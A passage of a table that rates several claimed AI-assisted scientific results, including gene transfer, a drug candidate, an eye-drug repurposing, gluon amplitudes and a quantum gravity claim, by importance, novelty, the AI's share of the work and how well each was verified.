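| Co-scientist and gene transfer | Useful to specialists; wider importance unknown | Modest, because earlier papers held the pieces | Proposed and ranked the hypotheses; people chose the question and did the experiments | Penadés's group confirmed the mechanism before consulting the AI |
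| Anthropic's enzyme system | Unknown | Disputed by the Copenhagen group | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rentosertib | High if larger trials succeed | New drug, and a known protein used as a target for a new disease | Low; software did two bounded tasks | Early trial in 71 patients; benefit uncertain |
| Robin and ripasudil | High if it works in patients | New use proposed for an existing drug | Proposed treatments and experiments and analysed data; people chose the disease and did the laboratory work | Cells in a dish only |
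| Gluon amplitudes | Useful to specialists; wider importance unknown | New general formula for a problem people had found | Proposed and proved the formula; people chose the problem | The physicists checked the proof by hand |
| Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity | Very high if right | Disputed | Helped with calculations and proofs; exact share unknown | No experimental test; independent review still needed |
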